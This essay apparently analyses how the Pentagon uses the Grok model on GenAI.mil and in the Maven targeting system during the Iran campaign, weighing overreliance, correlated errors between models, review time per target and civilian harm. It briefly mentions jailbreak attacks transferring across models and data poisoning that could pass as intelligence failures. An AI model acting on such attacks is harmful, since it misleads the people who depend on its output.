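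Indiscriminate doubt lowers accuracy. When advice is right 75 percent of the time, people who follow a share x of the right advice and override a share y of the wrong advice have an accuracy of 0.75x + 0.25y. Accepting everything gives 75 percent. Rejecting one answer in five at random gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 percent. A warning label that only makes staff more doubtful would therefore lower their accuracy. To help, the label has to appear on the wrong answers, but a model that is confidently wrong will leave it off.

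**Forced independent judgment** means people record their own answer before they see the model's. The physicians and the cadets both did this and performed fairly well, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show how much this step contributed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a stricter version. When people saw the model's two best candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time if it was right and 61 percent if it was wrong. When they instead answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, the researchers didn't find the same pattern of overreliance. For important judgments, an office could have one analyst read the captured report while another works from Grok's summary, but doing this for every document would use up the time Grok is supposed to save.

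**A second opinion from another model** is the easiest remedy, since GenAI.mil already offers several models. It helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only two or three questions, and nearly every error will show up as a disagreement. If they share half of their errors, they will agree on a wrong answer 25 times.

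Readers also check less carefully when the models agree. Suppose they catch only 40 percent of the 25 errors on which both models agree, so 15 get through. Even if the disagreements lead them to catch all 25 of the first model's other errors, the office sends out more mistakes than the 10 that wary reviewers missed with one model.

The figure of one half is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect models to share errors. Their makers train them on much of the same web text with similar methods, so a false claim that is common online may end up in all of them. They may also misread an ambiguous file in the same way, much as one attack often worked on several models in the Gray Swan competition.

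Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgment, formal dissent, and a record of what the AI contributed, but she has no measurements of how well this works. By the arithmetic above, human judgment matters more than the number of models, because an analyst who has read the original and hasn't yet seen Grok's answer is less likely than ChatGPT to repeat Grok's mistake.

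## How military staff have used Grok, from paperwork to targeting

The harm a wrong answer does depends on what staff use Grok for. Most Pentagon staff can use it only for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, where it became available on August 31, 2026. But that June, a senior official had told a court under oath that Grok was part of the software US forces used to strike targets in Iran.

### Unclassified work on GenAI.mil

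More than 1.7 million of the department's three million staff had used GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff had only Gemini on the portal until August 31, so the number shows demand for a chatbot but not for Grok. It also counts everyone who has used the portal since December, when Hegseth told the whole department to log in, whether they tried it once or use it every day.

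The number of agents on the portal is even harder to interpret. On May 1, the department counted hundreds of thousands. Two weeks later, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that the portal had deployed over 60,000 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). The larger figure may include agents that staff built but never deployed.

Most of the known tasks are paperwork. A person familiar with how the military uses OpenAI's tools told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and consists of routine personnel, logistics and contracting documents. Vincent gives the example of filling out travel forms. A mistake on a travel form usually does little harm and is easy to fix.

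Some unclassified questions are more serious. Stanley said agents on the portal search the US Code for legal requirements and give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict." Even without using classified material, an officer could ask whether he may bomb a bridge that civilians also use and get a confident wrong answer.

The department offers free live and on-demand training for each model, Lopez reports. By mid-May, when the portal had over 1.2 million users, Stanley said more than 30,000 people had been trained, or about one user in forty. Others may have learned to use chatbots elsewhere, but most users evidently started without the department's training.

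Users' reported reactions also come mostly from the months when Gemini was the only model on the portal. In December 2025, DefenseScoop, the news site Vincent writes for, reported that users had mixed reactions and many questions. The few reported opinions of Grok, such as praise for its speed from users of the Maven targeting software, come from before it was added to the portal or from classified work.

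### Why a pollution lawsuit revealed Grok's role in Iran

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without air pollution permits. The turbines power xAI's Colossus 2 data center. On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off Grok's power supply. Its main evidence was a sworn declaration by Stanley.

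According to the Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security." He described Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both secret and top secret networks. He also gave the example of Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, in which US forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

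Stanley swore to these numbers, and lying would be a crime, so they are probably accurate. But he was writing to show that the military needed Grok, so he had no reason to mention its mistakes. The Justice Department also argued that the court had no role in reviewing the government's reasons for wanting the case dismissed.

The government's wording changed between the declaration and the brief. In the longest published extract of the declaration, which The Debrief quotes, Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows enabled" the strikes. MSS stands for Maven Smart System, and "frontier" normally refers to the most advanced AI models. In the brief, the Justice Department's lawyers made Grok the subject of the sentence and mentioned Maven in parentheses. *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026), published in The Hill, gave the lawyers' version. The Debrief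 went further and wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, a claim unsupported by anything Stanley is known to have written.

xAI had its own reasons to stress Grok's military importance. In an October 12 brief to an appeals court, the company wrote that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). It cited declarations from the lower court, so this is not independent confirmation. The government repeated the 2,000-target claim on October 23, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports, again relying on Stanley.

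The argument hasn't worked so far. On October 19, the judge refused the Justice Department's bid to end the case, and on October 30, the judge refused xAI's (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

### What Grok did inside Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find threats in drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to sixteen hours a day. It now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. In Iran, commanders used it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Much of that work doesn't need a language model, since separate image-recognition programs can spot a missile launcher in a photograph.

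C4ISRNET (2026) reports that Stanley said Grok supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" in Maven but didn't explain how operators used it in combat. Fields quotes a longer list of tasks Grok is equipped to do, including writing reports, planning, predicting supply needs and analyzing an adversary's positions. Any of these could have contributed to a strike, but Grok's role would be much smaller if it summarized intercepted messages for a targeting officer than if it chose the target.

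Claude may have done some of the work credited to Grok. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* notes that Claude originally powered Maven's language features. In March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said Claude had helped strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a similar figure for Maven as a whole.

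C4ISRNET places Stanley's 96 hours in the first four days of the war. If that is right, about half of his 2,000 targets could be the same ones that other sources credited to Claude, and Grok must have been working inside Maven within days of the agreement that news outlets reported on February 23. But Spill points out that Stanley gave no dates, so he may have meant a later period when Grok had taken over more of the work.

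Stanley wrote that the department uses "derivatives" of xAI's commercial models, under the name Grok Gov Model. The military version therefore probably has at least some of the public models' weaknesses, although xAI may have removed others in further training.

### One target every 2.9 minutes

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is one every 2.9 minutes on average. The time spent reviewing each target would equal that interval only if a single team handled all the targets one after another.

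At the same overall pace, ten teams working around the clock would each have about 29 minutes per target. Giving every target a full hour would take about 21 teams. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven had over 50,000 users, so the military could certainly have had that many teams working in parallel, though most users presumably don't review targets.

Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war, since air bases and command bunkers don't move. If they had already vetted 1,500 of the 2,000, the remaining 500 would have averaged one every 11.5 minutes. Preparing targets early is also risky, because a building's use can change after planners put it on a target list.

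The pace therefore doesn't show whether the reviews were rushed or careful. The claimed rate of target generation is more worrying. In an analysis for the military lawyers and scholars' forum at West Point's Lieber Institute, quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett wrote that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. Over 96 hours, that rate would produce 96,000 candidates, and 2,000 is about 2 percent of that total. Some person or system has to select which 2 percent people look at. If Grok ranked the candidates, it could have strongly influenced the campaign even if officers checked every target they struck.

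C4ISRNET reports that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top secret network, which Stanley equated to as many as six million pages. Six million pages would be 120 a day for each of Maven's 50,000 users, and more per person if only some of them use that network. Staff can't be reading all of it, so they depend on software to decide what matters. Stanley didn't say how much of Maven's text Grok processes.

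To judge how Grok performed, an outsider would need to know at least:

- what Grok was asked to do, and whether officers saw its output as a summary, a ranked list or a recommendation to strike;
- which version it was, and which targets Claude or other software had already handled;
- who checked its output, and whether they looked at the original images and reports or only at Grok's account of them;
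- how many errors reviewers found, and how many came to light only after a strike.

The last of these matters most. Suppose Grok was wrong about 2 percent of the 2,000 targets, or 40 of them. If reviewers caught 90 percent of those errors, four wrong targets would get through, and if they caught 40 percent, 24 would. Stanley's statement is consistent with either outcome, and also with Grok having made no errors.

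### Rules on human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before the military can develop or field them.

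The directive probably doesn't cover Grok's work in Maven. It applies to weapon systems, including those that find or prioritize targets for an operator to choose from. Maven is planning software, and the aircraft that drops the bomb may not be connected to it. A language model can therefore shape a list of targets without the reviews that the department requires for an autonomous drone, even though the list might affect far more strikes.

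The law of war still requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and commanders remain responsible for that whatever software they use. The AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover planning software as well as weapons, and call for human judgment and for testing throughout a system's life. But neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate, so an officer could nominally comply by approving a target list he had barely examined.

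In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to reserve life-and-death military decisions for humans, according to The Debrief. It would also restrict the use of AI in nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A law like this would address the fear of a machine that fires by itself, but it would do less about a model that only prepares information, unless it also required the person making the decision to see the underlying evidence.

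### What is known about errors

The worst known mistake of the war was the strike on a primary school in Minab on the war's first day. Spill reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association reports more than 170. The association cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether AI software helped select the school. Stanley's statement gave no dates or target names, so it neither connects Grok to the strike nor rules out a connection.

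Nobody can attribute a share of the civilian deaths to Maven, let alone to Grok, without knowing how many strikes went wrong because of bad information. Dorsey and Moffett cite estimates of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths by May, and argue that these cast serious doubt on claims that AI has made war more precise. They may be right, but civilians can also die when the military correctly identifies a target and accepts the risk to people nearby.

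A critic of GenAI.mil conceded in September that there had not yet been a catastrophic breach, but Foreign Policy In Focus warned that this was no guarantee for the future. The alleged Accenture leak that emerged in October involved Claude, not Grok.

A lack of publicly reported errors is weak evidence that a classified system is reliable. The people who see its mistakes can't legally describe them to reporters, and a successful poisoning attack may look like an ordinary intelligence failure. Investigators might also blame the officer who approved a target and never check the model's output. Suppose each serious error has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. After ten errors, there would still be a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that the public had heard of none. A record with no reported errors would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely if Grok had made no serious errors as if it had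 made ten.

### The claimed benefits and the critics' replies

The Pentagon's strongest claims are about speed. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He wrote in the same statement that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds," which presumably refers to a different step. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

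These are real military advantages if the targets were right. Faster software could also make targeting more careful, since an analyst who no longer watches video for sixteen hours is less likely to miss something through exhaustion. But if commanders use the time saved to strike ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the attention it used to.

Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to three million users. He had shown that it was fast and widely used, but he gave no measure of its accuracy, so he hadn't established that it works. He also didn't mention Grok in that testimony, so its contribution to the 13,000 targets is as uncertain as its contribution to the 2,000.

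Dorsey and Moffett reply that such systems put "new layers of abstraction" between commanders and the consequences of their decisions. An officer who reads a tidy summary may not notice that it rests on one old photograph. The objection is plausible, and the experiments on overreliance give it some support, but Dorsey and Moffett argue only that this could happen and don't show that it did in Iran.

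In Foreign Policy In Focus, Cody objects to using GenAI.mil for paperwork. He argues that people tell a friendly chatbot more than they would put on a form, and that daily use will make them less careful about what they upload. To show how easily caution fails, he cites military enthusiasts who posted restricted documents on a video game's forums to win arguments about weapons. No chatbot was involved, so the example is better evidence that people are careless with restricted material than that GenAI.mil makes them more careless. The Pentagon could find out whether it does by checking samples of stored chats for material that doesn't belong there.

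Stanley's declaration also weakens one of the Pentagon's arguments. In January, Hegseth wanted systems in which the department could quickly replace any model that performed badly. Five months later, Stanley told a court that restricting Grok's power supply or computing capacity would severely affect many of the tools that military and civilian staff use. His concern was partly about future upgrades. A copy of Grok already running on classified servers wouldn't necessarily stop if the turbines in Mississippi shut down. But if losing Grok would do as much damage as he said, the department would find it hard to drop the model over a security flaw.
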